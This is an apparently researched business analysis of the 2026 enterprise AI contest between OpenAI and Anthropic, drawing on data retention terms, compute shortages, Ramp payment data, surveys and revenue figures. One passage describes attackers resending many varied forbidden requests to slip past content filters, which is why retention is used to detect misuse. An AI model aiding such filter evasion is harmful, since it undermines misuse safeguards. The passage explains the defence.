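as much as 16 years of tokens. A supplier that makes installation quicker or more likely to succeed can easily win such a customer from a slightly cheaper rival.

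OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on consulting firms for much of this work. Asplund names Accenture, Capgemini, Infosys, PwC and TCS as distributors of OpenAI's products and counts them among OpenAI's advantages over Anthropic. Both AI companies have also set up ventures to build AI into clients' operations. OpenAI's venture was reportedly valued at $10 billion before new investment.

Consultants have less reason to favour one AI company than Asplund's argument suggests. They charge for the installation whichever model the client chooses, and large consulting firms can work with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has consulting partners too, and several of them endorsed its new data safeguards in September.

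*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026, about 19% of its revenue and slightly more than it spent on personnel. Anthropic therefore did not rely on Claude's reputation alone, but the figure covers much more than installation and may include cloud providers' share of sales. Neither company clearly led in installation help, and no public figures show how many customers chose a supplier because of it.

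### The 30-day rule for Claude Fable 5

Some businesses, especially banks, law firms and hospitals, use AI under zero data retention, which means the supplier keeps neither their requests nor the answers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it stopped offering this arrangement for its most powerful models. The company would keep prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform, including cloud services, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). The rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* told customers that month.

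Anthropic introduced the rule to catch misuse that is invisible in a single request. An attacker may, for example, send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the filters. If a filter stops 99% of them and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%.

A system that checks each request without storing it can't detect that the same customer has tried 299 times before. Stored data can also reveal that someone is using a company's stolen password or has spread parts of an attack over several accounts.

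The reasoning is sound, and Anthropic had evidence of a problem. According to Nolan, it estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, though not all of those violations were necessarily dangerous.

Anthropic's staff could not normally read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open one if, for example, an automated system had flagged it, and a log recorded every access. Some customers still found this arrangement unacceptable. A bank that lets another company hold its data may have to notify its clients and change its contracts with them, and some rules limit who may see legal or medical material.

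*While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an adviser to companies adopting AI, who said that many of these companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule and that the industry "totally rejected it". The second remark is an exaggeration, since the rule changed nothing for businesses without a zero-retention agreement, and those with one could keep using Anthropic's other models, such as Opus 4.8, on the old terms.

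*OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, as saying that regulators imposed the rule, but Anthropic has consistently described it as its own safety measure.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic changed their data terms

OpenAI used the complaints to its advantage. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 19 August, promised to keep offering zero retention to eligible API customers. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests without letting OpenAI's staff read the requests.

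On 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable without any data retention. Pressure from customers explains the system better than OpenAI's announcement 13 days earlier, because Anthropic had designed it with more than 100 customers, including several of the largest American banks, and that would have taken longer than 13 days. OpenAI's announcement may still have affected the date.

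| | Anthropic's rule of 9 June | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text? | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, if it chooses |
| Who can read text that the system flags? | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer | The customer's own reviewers |
| Who receives the warning? | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI learns only its type and severity | The customer |

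In both new systems, the customer can hold the data and automated software does the monitoring. Despite its promise, OpenAI says in its developer documentation that it may make particular models ineligible for zero retention. A bank that chose OpenAI in August to avoid a rule like Anthropic's therefore had no guarantee that OpenAI wouldn't introduce one later.

In November, 30-day data retention was still the default for Fable, including the new Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Covered Models*, 2026). But *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that by 23 November enterprise customers could keep the data on their own servers. OpenAI's clearest advantage lasted from June until about September, when Anthropic restored zero retention for eligible customers.

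The retention rule probably reduced Anthropic's sales of Fable. Kharazian considered the model's adoption disappointing and blamed both its price and the rule. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus, so the two causes are hard to separate. A customer put off by either could switch to Opus and remain with Anthropic.

GPT-5.5 cannot have gained much from the dispute. It was OpenAI's best generally available model for only the first 30 days of the rule, until 9 July. Anthropic had withdrawn Fable for 19 of those days because of a government order, so the two models competed directly for about 11 days.

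Some companies trusted neither supplier. In July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that businesses were not only paying for AI but also revealing their knowledge by using it. Microsoft sells competing products, so he had a commercial interest in saying this, and OpenAI and Anthropic both say they do not train models on enterprise customers' data without permission. Forlini still found companies looking at open models they could run themselves. Doing so would give them control of their data, but they would have to find the technical staff and might have to accept a less capable model.

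### Computing capacity

A customer who has chosen a model still needs the supplier to have enough chips to run it. When demand exceeds capacity, suppliers usually limit how many tokens each customer can use in a minute. For example, an overnight job of 600 million tokens takes five hours at a limit of 2 million tokens a minute. If the supplier halves the limit, the job takes ten hours and may not be finished when the office opens.

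Anthropic had this problem more severely than OpenAI in the spring. According to Franzen, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had sought more computing capacity than cloud providers were willing to supply, and that its contracts do not guarantee that capacity will be delivered when Anthropic wants it.

The shortage also reflects how hard it is for Anthropic to decide how much computing capacity to order, since it has to turn customers away if it orders too little and could be ruined if it orders too much. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, 80% of it from usage-based sales, and many customers had made no long-term commitment. But the company has to commit to capacity for years and may have to pay for it even if nobody uses it. One equipment lease alone will cost about $125 billion over five years, or $25 billion a year, which is more than three quarters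 of Anthropic's annual revenue at its first-half pace.

OpenAI had bet on growth earlier and more heavily than Anthropic. Asplund lists contracts worth $300 billion with Oracle, $138 billion with Amazon and $100 billion with Nvidia. He compares the two companies to nightclubs. The one with the best model attracts a crowd, the queue grows, and people leave for the other. He says developers frustrated by Claude's limits were moving back to OpenAI for GPT-5.5, and that this pattern explains why neither company has pulled far ahead.

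The theory fits the spring of 2026 well, but Asplund gives no count of the developers who moved, and some of them were also reacting to the faults in Claude Code.

Anthropic's revenue kept rising throughout the shortage, so lack of capacity seems to have limited its growth without shrinking its business. OpenAI probably gained some business that Anthropic had no capacity to serve. GPT-5.5 deserves less credit for those sales, because a model that was merely good enough could have won them.

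Capacity was still scarce in the autumn. In October, Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Large customers could protect themselves by negotiating guaranteed capacity or keeping a second supplier ready.

### The Pentagon's designation and the June order

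In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government normally uses this label for suppliers whose products might let an enemy spy on or sabotage military systems. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and its October prospectus still listed the legal fight among the risks to its business.

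The designation could hurt Anthropic's commercial sales to companies that also work for the military. For example, a manufacturer might earn a tenth of its revenue from military aircraft. If it can't use Claude for that work, it has to either keep two AI systems separate or choose one supplier for everything. Using one supplier is simpler, and OpenAI would be an obvious choice.

Anthropic's total sales show no sign of such losses. Its run-rate revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and early April, and its revenue for the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier. But growth this fast could hide a considerable loss. If the designation had reduced first-half revenue by 5%, Anthropic would have lost about $860 million, and its revenue would have grown 14-fold instead of almost 15-fold. Only a comparison of military contractors with similar companies could show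 whether that happened.

The government's order of 12 June had a more direct effect on customers. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a statement quoted in JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*, Anthropic said it had to "abruptly disable" both models for everyone to comply. Its other models stayed available, so a business that had just started using Fable could go back to Opus 4.8, but it had to switch without notice and do without Fable for 19 days.

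The government's request that OpenAI give GPT-5.6 to selected partners first was less disruptive because it delayed a new product rather than taking away a model customers were already using.

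## Do payment records and surveys show customers moving?

Between spring and autumn 2026, a growing share of the American businesses in Ramp's payment records paid Anthropic, while the share paying OpenAI stayed close to 40%. OpenAI had no visible gain in customers after it released GPT-5.5, but had one in September, when it released GPT-6 Astra. Surveys of buyers sometimes put OpenAI well ahead, mostly because they measure something other than payments.

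### Ramp's monthly figures

Ramp counts a business as an OpenAI customer in any month when it pays OpenAI any amount with a Ramp card or through Ramp's bill payments. Ramp acknowledges that its index misses employees' personal accounts and free tools. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) adds that the index leaves out large corporations that use other expense systems, such as American Express. Startups and technology firms are also overrepresented among Ramp's customers, so its percentages do not apply to American business as a whole.

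Anthropic's rise in this group began long before GPT-5.5. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* reports that 14.3% of the businesses paid Anthropic and 35.8% paid OpenAI in October 2025. By March 2026, the share paying Anthropic had more than doubled to 30.6%, while the share paying OpenAI was almost unchanged at 35.2% (Ramp, 2026).

The table continues the series to October 2026, with each month's figures as Ramp first published them. Changes are in percentage points.

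| Month of 2026 | Anthropic | Change | OpenAI | Change | Main releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February (old method) | 24.4% | | | | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex |
| March (old method) | 30.6% | +6.2 | 35.2% | | GPT-5.4 |
| April (old method) | 34.4% | +3.8 | 32.3% | −2.9 | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 |
| April (new method) | 38.5% | | 39.6% | | |
| May | 41.0% | +2.5 | 39.5% | −0.1 | Opus 4.8 |
| June | 42.4% | +1.4 | 39.5% | −0.1 | Fable 5 |
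| July | 43.5% | +1.1 | 39.7% | +0.2 | GPT-5.6, Opus 5 |
| August | 43.8% | +0.3 | 39.8% | +0.1 | |
| September | 43.8% | +0.2 | 40.6% | +1.1 | GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 |
| October | 44.8% | +1.1 | 40.6% | 0.0 | |

The changes do not always match the difference between two rows, because Ramp revises earlier months as late payments come in. For example, it later lowered both companies' August figures by 0.3 points.

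April appears twice because Ramp changed its method in June to capture more of what businesses spend on the two companies. The new April figures are May's totals minus May's changes. The revision added about 7 points to OpenAI's share and 4 to Anthropic's. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that Anthropic had taken the lead in April, but under the new method OpenAI was still a point ahead that month, and Anthropic passed it in May.

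The sample also grew, from more than 50,000 businesses in May (VentureBeat, 2026) to more than 85,000 in the autumn. New Ramp customers may differ from old ones, so part of any change could come from who joined. But this is unlikely to explain Anthropic's lead of 4.2 points in October, which is too large and too steady.

### Most customers pay both companies

Anthropic did not gain mainly at OpenAI's expense. On the new method, it added 6.3 points between April and October, and OpenAI added 1. In May, Ramp reported that 52% of the businesses that used either company used both. If that applies to April's shares on the old method, the proportion paying at least one of them was

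(34.4 + 32.3) ÷ 1.52 = 43.9%.

About 23% of all businesses in the sample then paid both, 12% paid only Anthropic and 9% paid only OpenAI.

Ramp reported at the same time that 43% of Anthropic's customers had "switched" from another AI supplier. Ramp must have been using the word loosely, since by this calculation about two thirds of Anthropic's customers were still paying OpenAI. Many had presumably moved some of their work to Claude and kept their ChatGPT seats.

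The shift was clearer among new buyers. In early December 2025, companies buying AI for the first time split their spending 60 to 40 in OpenAI's favour. By mid-March, Anthropic was receiving more than 73% of it, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026). This shift happened before GPT-5.5 was released, and OpenAI would have had to reverse it to regain the lead in customers.

The overlap is greatest among firms that use AI heavily. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* looked at businesses that buy from model-serving platforms, which offer many companies' models, including cheap open ones. In June, the median firm in this group spent $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the median firm paying for AI. Of these firms, 93.2% also used Anthropic, 85.8% used OpenAI and 96.4% used at least one of them, so

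93.2 + 85.8 − 96.4 = 82.6%

used both. A firm like this can move most of its work from one company to the other without changing either company's adoption share.

### A few hundred firms supply most of the money

One percent of businesses account for 80% of what Ramp's customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. If this means 1% of the firms in the sample that pay for AI, it is about 475 firms. Kharazian describes them as largely venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies whose spending tends to rise and fall together.

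PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* reports that revenue has remained just as concentrated among a few customers as more businesses have started paying. It also reports that two customers, the programming tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, supplied close to a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. Both let their users choose among several companies' models, so Anthropic could lose a large sum if those users switched.

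The top 1% of spenders includes so few firms that measurements of their spending are unstable. Ramp first put their median for July at about $7,400 per employee, then raised it to $7,976 a month later. By November, SaaStr was reporting $9,873 for July. SaaStr concluded that the group's spending had peaked that month, since September's figure was 3% lower. A week later, Kharazian published October's figure, a new high of about $10,200.

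OpenAI did better in spending than in adoption, and spending is the better measure of where the contest was going. Kitson reported in August that OpenAI had grown faster than Anthropic so far in the third quarter. He does not name the measure, but it must be spending, because Anthropic gained more customers than OpenAI in both July and August. In October, spending on tokens grew 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic.

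October's difference is tiny in practice. If Anthropic starts with about 54% of spending on the two companies and OpenAI with 46%, a month at October's rates raises OpenAI's share by about 0.4 percentage points.

Ramp's weekly figures seem to contradict even that small gain. Between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October, Anthropic's share of token spending rose from 51.3% to 60.5%, and OpenAI's fell from 44.2% to 35.1%. Both results can be correct, because the gain was measured between whole months rather than two particular weeks. OpenAI may have had an unusually good week in late September, shortly after launching new models.

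Price also explains much of the weekly shift. OpenAI's share of the tokens fell by only 3 points, a third of the fall in its share of the money, because its average price dropped much further than Anthropic's. Ramp's total token volume rose 37.1% between the two weeks. OpenAI's part of it therefore grew by

(37.2 × 1.371) ÷ 40.2 − 1 = 27%,

while its customers paid it about 14% less. They were using more of OpenAI's models and getting them more cheaply, which is hardly what people usually mean by losing customers.

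### Engineers still do most of the spending

In November, Kharazian published the first figures on which departments spend the money. Engineering accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could classify, down from its summer high. Customer support's share had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, possibly because companies were installing chatbots to answer customers.

The figures help explain why the two companies competed so hard over coding agents. They also suggest that a strong new model is less of an advantage in the fastest-growing part of the market. A support chatbot answers many short, similar questions, and Kharazian expects such work to go to quick, cheap models. That had not yet hurt sales of the most advanced models, Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra, whose combined share of spending rose from 67.7% in September to 69.5% in October.

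Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) gives coding a smaller share, 44%, or $34.0 billion of the $77.3 billion that businesses spent on AI applications. Menlo classifies spending by what the application does, whereas Ramp classifies it by which department pays. An engineering team that builds an AI product for customers may spend heavily on tokens without using them to write code.

### What the other sources count

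In the week of 7 September, OpenRouter's customers spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024. OpenRouter passes its customers' requests on to AI models, so its records show almost immediately when they switch. But it misses most of the spending by large companies, which usually buy through negotiated contracts or cloud providers (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). More than half of OpenRouter's use comes from outside the United States.

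Menlo Ventures, which estimates the whole market for enterprise AI, found that Anthropic's share of API spending rose from 40% to 55% in a year, while OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31% and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. These shares leave out spending on seats, where OpenAI is relatively strong. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and OpenRouter, and OpenAI disputed its estimate the year before, so its numbers need some support from other sources.

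Both leaders could gain because Google and smaller suppliers lost share. Even a shrinking share could bring in more money, since Menlo puts total enterprise spending on AI at 5.4 times the previous year's level. If API spending grew at that rate, OpenAI's API sales to businesses multiplied by

5.4 × 31 ÷ 27 = 6.2,

Anthropic's by 7.4 and Google's by 2.3.

VentureBeat asked buyers about agent platforms, the software that controls which agents run, what each can access and what happens when a step fails. Marshall reports the August results, from 169 organisations with at least 100 employees. The respondents chose to take part and came disproportionately from mid-sized companies outside technology, almost the opposite of Ramp's heavy spenders. Of the 75 organisations that had OpenAI's agent platform, 52 (69%) named it as their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 (38%) that had Anthropic's.

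Chance could easily move the first percentage by 10 points and the second by 14, but a gap of 31 points is probably real for the people who answered. It is much less certain that the gap holds for other businesses. In earlier rounds, Microsoft led in April and May, Anthropic in June, and Microsoft again in July. Large organisations do not rebuild their agents every month, so most of those changes must come from differences in who responded.

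When VentureBeat asked which platforms the organisations were considering adopting, adding or replacing in the next year, 36 named Anthropic's and 41 named OpenAI's. Since 45 already used Anthropic's and 75 used OpenAI's, Anthropic drew more interest relative to its current use, though organisations often don't adopt the platforms they consider.

Futurum Group's *GPT-5.5 Raises the Stakes* reports a survey of 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms. OpenAI had the highest adoption at 57%, followed by Azure OpenAI (OpenAI's models sold through Microsoft's cloud) at 56%. The article gives no figure for Anthropic. A language model wrote it, and Futurum warns that no editor reviewed it. Because the article came out with GPT-5.5's launch, the survey can show how widely OpenAI was adopted beforehand, but not whether the new model increased adoption.

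### Why the results disagree

The table puts two of Ramp's measures beside those from Menlo, VentureBeat and Futurum, in that order.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses that paid, October | 44.8% | 40.6% | Not listed |
| Token spending, week to 23 October | 60.5% | 35.1% | 1.9% |
| API spending by businesses, 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Main agent platform, August | 11% | 33% | 24% |
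| Use by organisations, around April | No figure | 57% | 48% |

Anthropic leads on every measure of spending, while OpenAI leads in both surveys of use. An organisation can use ChatGPT widely and still pay Anthropic more for a smaller number of heavy users. Ramp's adoption figure falls between the two kinds of measure because it counts businesses that pay, regardless of how much they pay.

The agent platform survey also differs because VentureBeat counts companies by their main platform, while Menlo's measure is meant to credit the model's supplier. If a company runs Claude inside Microsoft's software and that is its main platform, VentureBeat counts it for Microsoft, even if every token comes from Anthropic. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through Amazon, Microsoft and Google's cloud businesses, so the difference could be large.

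The sources also cover different periods. OpenRouter's result, from four days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, covers one week, while Menlo compares two years. OpenAI could pass Anthropic for a week in September and still be far behind it over the year.

The spending figures deserve the most weight in judging who was ahead with enterprise customers in 2026. Ramp and Menlo have different methods and interests, yet their estimates of Anthropic's share are only about 5 points apart. The surveys are more useful as a warning about what the spending figures leave out, particularly the larger and less technical companies where OpenAI may be stronger.

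### Google and SpaceXAI

Google's results vary most. It receives 1.9% of token spending, but 48% of organisations use its AI. Google sells AI through its cloud and gives some of it away. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that Ramp's adoption data miss free tools such as Gemini and AI features inside other software. A company whose staff use Gemini in this way might appear in Futurum's survey but not in Ramp's records.

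Google is therefore a stronger rival than Ramp's figures suggest, especially for office work. The fall in its share of API spending, from 21% to 9% by Menlo's estimate, is harder to dismiss. Developers choosing a model for their own software increasingly chose one from another company.

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (listed as xAI on Ramp's dashboard), was growing fastest. The share of businesses paying it rose from 4.1% in September to 6.3% in October, while OpenAI's share did not change. Kharazian compares SpaceXAI's programming tools with Claude Code and its popular consumer agent, Grokbot, with Cowork. He expects a contest among three companies that will push prices down.

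So far it has gained customers faster than revenue. In late October it received 2.2% of token spending, down slightly from a month earlier. Businesses seem to have been trying its products alongside the ones they already had, as they did with Claude. Anthropic's rise shows how quickly such trials can lead to heavy spending.

### Did GPT-5.5 bring OpenAI customers?

OpenAI's share fell by 0.1 points in both May and June, the first two full months after it released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. If the model had attracted many businesses that were not already paying OpenAI, the share should have risen in at least one of those months.

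In May, Ramp asked whether GPT-5.5 and free Codex offers would "turn the tide", and Kharazian named growth in Codex subscriptions as one of the two things he would follow most closely the next month. Ramp's data can show the effect of a model release. Kharazian's *OpenAI growth rebounds following GPT-5 launch* reports that OpenAI's share rose by 1.5 points in August 2025, the month it released GPT-5. A rise of that size in May 2026 would have meant about 1,000 more businesses in Ramp's sample, easily enough to notice.

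GPT-5.5 may instead have stopped a decline, since OpenAI lost 2.9 points in April and almost nothing afterwards. But the April loss comes from Ramp's old method and the later figures from its new one, so the decline may have been mostly an effect of how Ramp counted. FRED Blog, which describes the series as it stood in October, finds that OpenAI's share levelled off after 2025. That would be a strange description if the revised series contained a fall as steep as April's.

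Anthropic's growth slowed from 6.2 points in March to 3.8 in April, 2.5 in May and 1.4 in June. GPT-5.5 was on sale for only the last eight days of April, so it is unlikely to explain much of the first drop. Claude Code's faults and usage limits could have put buyers off that spring whatever OpenAI released. A company also has fewer businesses left to win over as its share grows.

GPT-5.5 may have helped OpenAI in ways that adoption figures don't measure. Many of the most likely buyers were already paying OpenAI, and if one of them doubled its use of Codex in May, OpenAI's share would not rise. Free use doesn't appear in payment records, and some companies were waiting until June to buy the model through Amazon. Codex gained about a million weekly users between April and early July, but OpenAI has not said how many of them worked for paying businesses.

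OpenRouter gives a better test of spending, because its customers had GPT-5.5 within a day or so of its launch and could switch to it easily. If the September week was the first since early 2024 in which OpenAI led, Anthropic stayed ahead throughout the 11 weeks in which GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's best generally available model, though GPT-5.5 may have narrowed the gap.

GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July, had a clearer effect on spending than on customer numbers. OpenAI's share of businesses rose by only 0.2 points in July and 0.1 in August, but Sol accounted for 23% of spending on OpenAI's models within about a month, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Customers would probably have spent some of this money on GPT-5.5 otherwise, since Sol replaced it at the same price. Kharazian thought that OpenAI's latest products, which appealed to developers, might explain its faster growth that summer.

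Claude Fable 5 is a useful comparison because it was the strongest model on the market and still had little visible effect. Anthropic gained 1.4 points in June, when it released the model, and 1.1 in July, less than in any of the preceding months. Fable made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent there. In July it brought in about three quarters as much money as Sol. Its price and data terms limited sales, and the government order kept it off the market for most of June.

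Customers switched more readily between one company's models than between companies. In Ramp's breakdown of July spending on Claude models, which Willison reproduces, Opus 4.8 had 28.0% and Opus 4.7, then three months old, had 1.7%. By July, a business that had chosen Claude over GPT-5.5 in April had probably replaced the model it chose.

Of these models, GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, best matches the timing of customers' moves. OpenAI's share of businesses rose by 1.1 points that month, after changing by no more than 0.2 points in any of the previous four months. Spending on OpenRouter shifted toward OpenAI within days, and a chart of Ramp's data showed Astra overtaking Fable. These figures cover different groups of customers, which makes a coincidence less likely.

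Even so, Astra was not the only cause of OpenAI's gains. It cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.5, so spending could rise without customers doing more work with it. OpenAI also promised in August to keep offering zero data retention, and in September it released the much cheaper GPT-6 Sol. Its gain in customers stopped in October, when its share was flat and Anthropic's rose 1.1 points.

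## What do the two companies' own revenue figures show?

Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI took in about $10 billion. Anthropic probably earned two to three times as much from businesses as OpenAI did. OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled that quarter. They seem to have grown by only about a tenth in the second quarter, when GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's best model most of the time.

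### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October covered the period up to June, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. The quarterly figures are unaudited, but they are more reliable than the earlier run-rates and leaks because investors can sue a company that misstates its results in a prospectus.

Anthropic's shares were trading on Nasdaq by 19 November. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the initial share sale was the largest ever. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Anthropic (2026) reports a final sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total. OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, so its figures still come from investor calls and reporters' sources.

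| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth | OpenAI's revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | about 130% | $5.7 billion | |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | $6.7 billion | 18% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | $10 billion | almost 50% |

Anthropic's second and third quarters come from Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The first quarter is what remains of the first half:

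$16,286 million − $11,555 million = $4,731 million.

A similar calculation from OpenAI's growth rate puts its first-quarter revenue at about $5.7 billion ($6.7 billion ÷ 1.18). OpenAI was therefore still ahead in the first quarter, and Anthropic passed it in the second.

The accounts also support the run-rates Anthropic claimed before April. Those run-rates work out to monthly revenue of $0.75 billion at the end of 2025 and $2.5 billion in early April. Actual revenue in the first quarter averaged $1.6 billion a month, which is between the two.

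Anthropic's net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion, but Nolan explains that $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debts that holders can exchange for shares. The charge arose because the notes became more valuable as the company did, and it used no cash. Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million.

In the third quarter, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented on short contracts, which costs much more than power ordered years ahead, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

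### Did GPT-5.5 slow Anthropic's growth?

Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The increase also shrank in dollars, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

This happened after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, but the dates don't fit well with GPT-5.5 being the cause. It was OpenAI's best generally available model for 69 of the second quarter's 91 days, yet Anthropic grew faster in that quarter than in any other of the year. GPT-5.6 then replaced GPT-5.5 eight days into the third quarter.

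Quarterly totals can hide a change that starts halfway through, so it helps to look at run-rates as well. Bloomberg's October comparison of Anthropic with OpenAI reports that Anthropic announced a run-rate of $65 billion in July. That was more than double the figure for early April. The third quarter's revenue, multiplied up to a year, comes to

$16.96 billion × 4 = $67.8 billion,

which is only 4% higher than the July figure. The two numbers use different methods, but they suggest that Anthropic grew quickly until about July and much more slowly after that.

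Around then, on 9 July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and its combined desktop application, and it began cutting prices at the end of the month. Anthropic had just restored Fable 5 after the government's order. In Ramp's records, spending per employee at the heaviest-spending firms was slightly lower in September than in July.

Anthropic's price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Price reductions and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million, according to the amended prospectus quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. If Anthropic had earned that money, its growth would have been 52%, still far below 144%.

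A shortage of computing power may have mattered more. Anthropic paid a premium for $5.0 billion of short-term capacity, which companies don't usually do unless they badly need it. It may have been unable to fully serve some customers. If so, some of the slowdown had nothing to do with the quality of OpenAI's models.

Growth of 47% in three months is also slow only compared with early 2026. Bloomberg puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at about $4.6 billion. The first half of that year brought in $1.16 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, and the third quarter brought in $1.38 billion. That leaves about $2.1 billion for the fourth quarter, roughly 50% more than in the third. The first two quarters of 2026, when coding agents became popular, may have been the exception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects growth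 to pick up again in the fourth quarter of 2026.

To show that OpenAI caused the slowdown, one would need the spending of individual customers before and after each release. Neither company publishes that.

### Anthropic's largest customers

At the end of September, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. More than 1,900 had brought in over $1 million and about 250 over $10 million.

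The top five customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is

0.25 × $33.2 billion = $8.3 billion,

or an average of about $1.7 billion each. If one average member of this group left, Anthropic would lose 5% of its revenue. In the third quarter that would have been about $850 million, or 1.4 times the $600 million that price cuts and discounts cost.

Anthropic's top five customers cannot include the cloud providers as resellers. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so counting them would push the top five's share well above 25%. According to an earlier report, Cursor and GitHub Copilot alone supplied close to a quarter of revenue. Anthropic therefore probably depends less on its two largest customers than it did then, though it still relies heavily on a few.

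Most of its growth came from customers it already had. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which by the usual definition means that customers from a year earlier were now paying nine times as much. Total quarterly revenue had multiplied by 12.3 over the year. If the two figures cover similar periods, existing customers supplied about

9 ÷ 12.3 = 73%

of third-quarter revenue. Ramp's adoption share misses this kind of growth entirely.

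Such growth can also reverse quickly, because most of the revenue depends on how much customers use the products. Customers can also leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic's own commitments came to about $895.4 billion by the November amendment, or 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

### OpenAI's revenue from businesses

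OpenAI gave investors its third-quarter figures on 10 November. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* was first to report the $10 billion total. Bloomberg confirmed it through its own source in a report that The Straits Times published as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gave the same total to *The Wall Street Journal*, so it is well supported even without a public filing.

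In August, Friar told shareholders that most of OpenAI's revenue now came from enterprise customers, up from about 40% at the start of the year, according to a CNBC report relayed by IT之家 in *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026). In November, she said enterprise and consumer customers each accounted for half. She added that enterprise revenue had doubled since the second quarter and consumer revenue had risen 20%, according to a *Journal* report cited by 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*.

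The November figures fit together. If each half was $5 billion, the second quarter's revenue was

$5 billion ÷ 2 + $5 billion ÷ 1.2 = $6.7 billion,

which is exactly the total the *Journal* had reported. Applying the 40% share to the first quarter gives a rough series.

| OpenAI's revenue | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise customers | $2.3 billion | $2.5 billion | $5.0 billion |
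| Consumers | $3.4 billion | $4.2 billion | $5.0 billion |

On these estimates, enterprise revenue grew by about 10% in the second quarter and 100% in the third. The second-quarter figure is uncertain because Friar's 40% was approximate. If the true share was 37%, growth was 19%, and if it was 42%, growth was 5%. Even 19% is weak for a quarter in which OpenAI released a model for business use at twice the old price per token.

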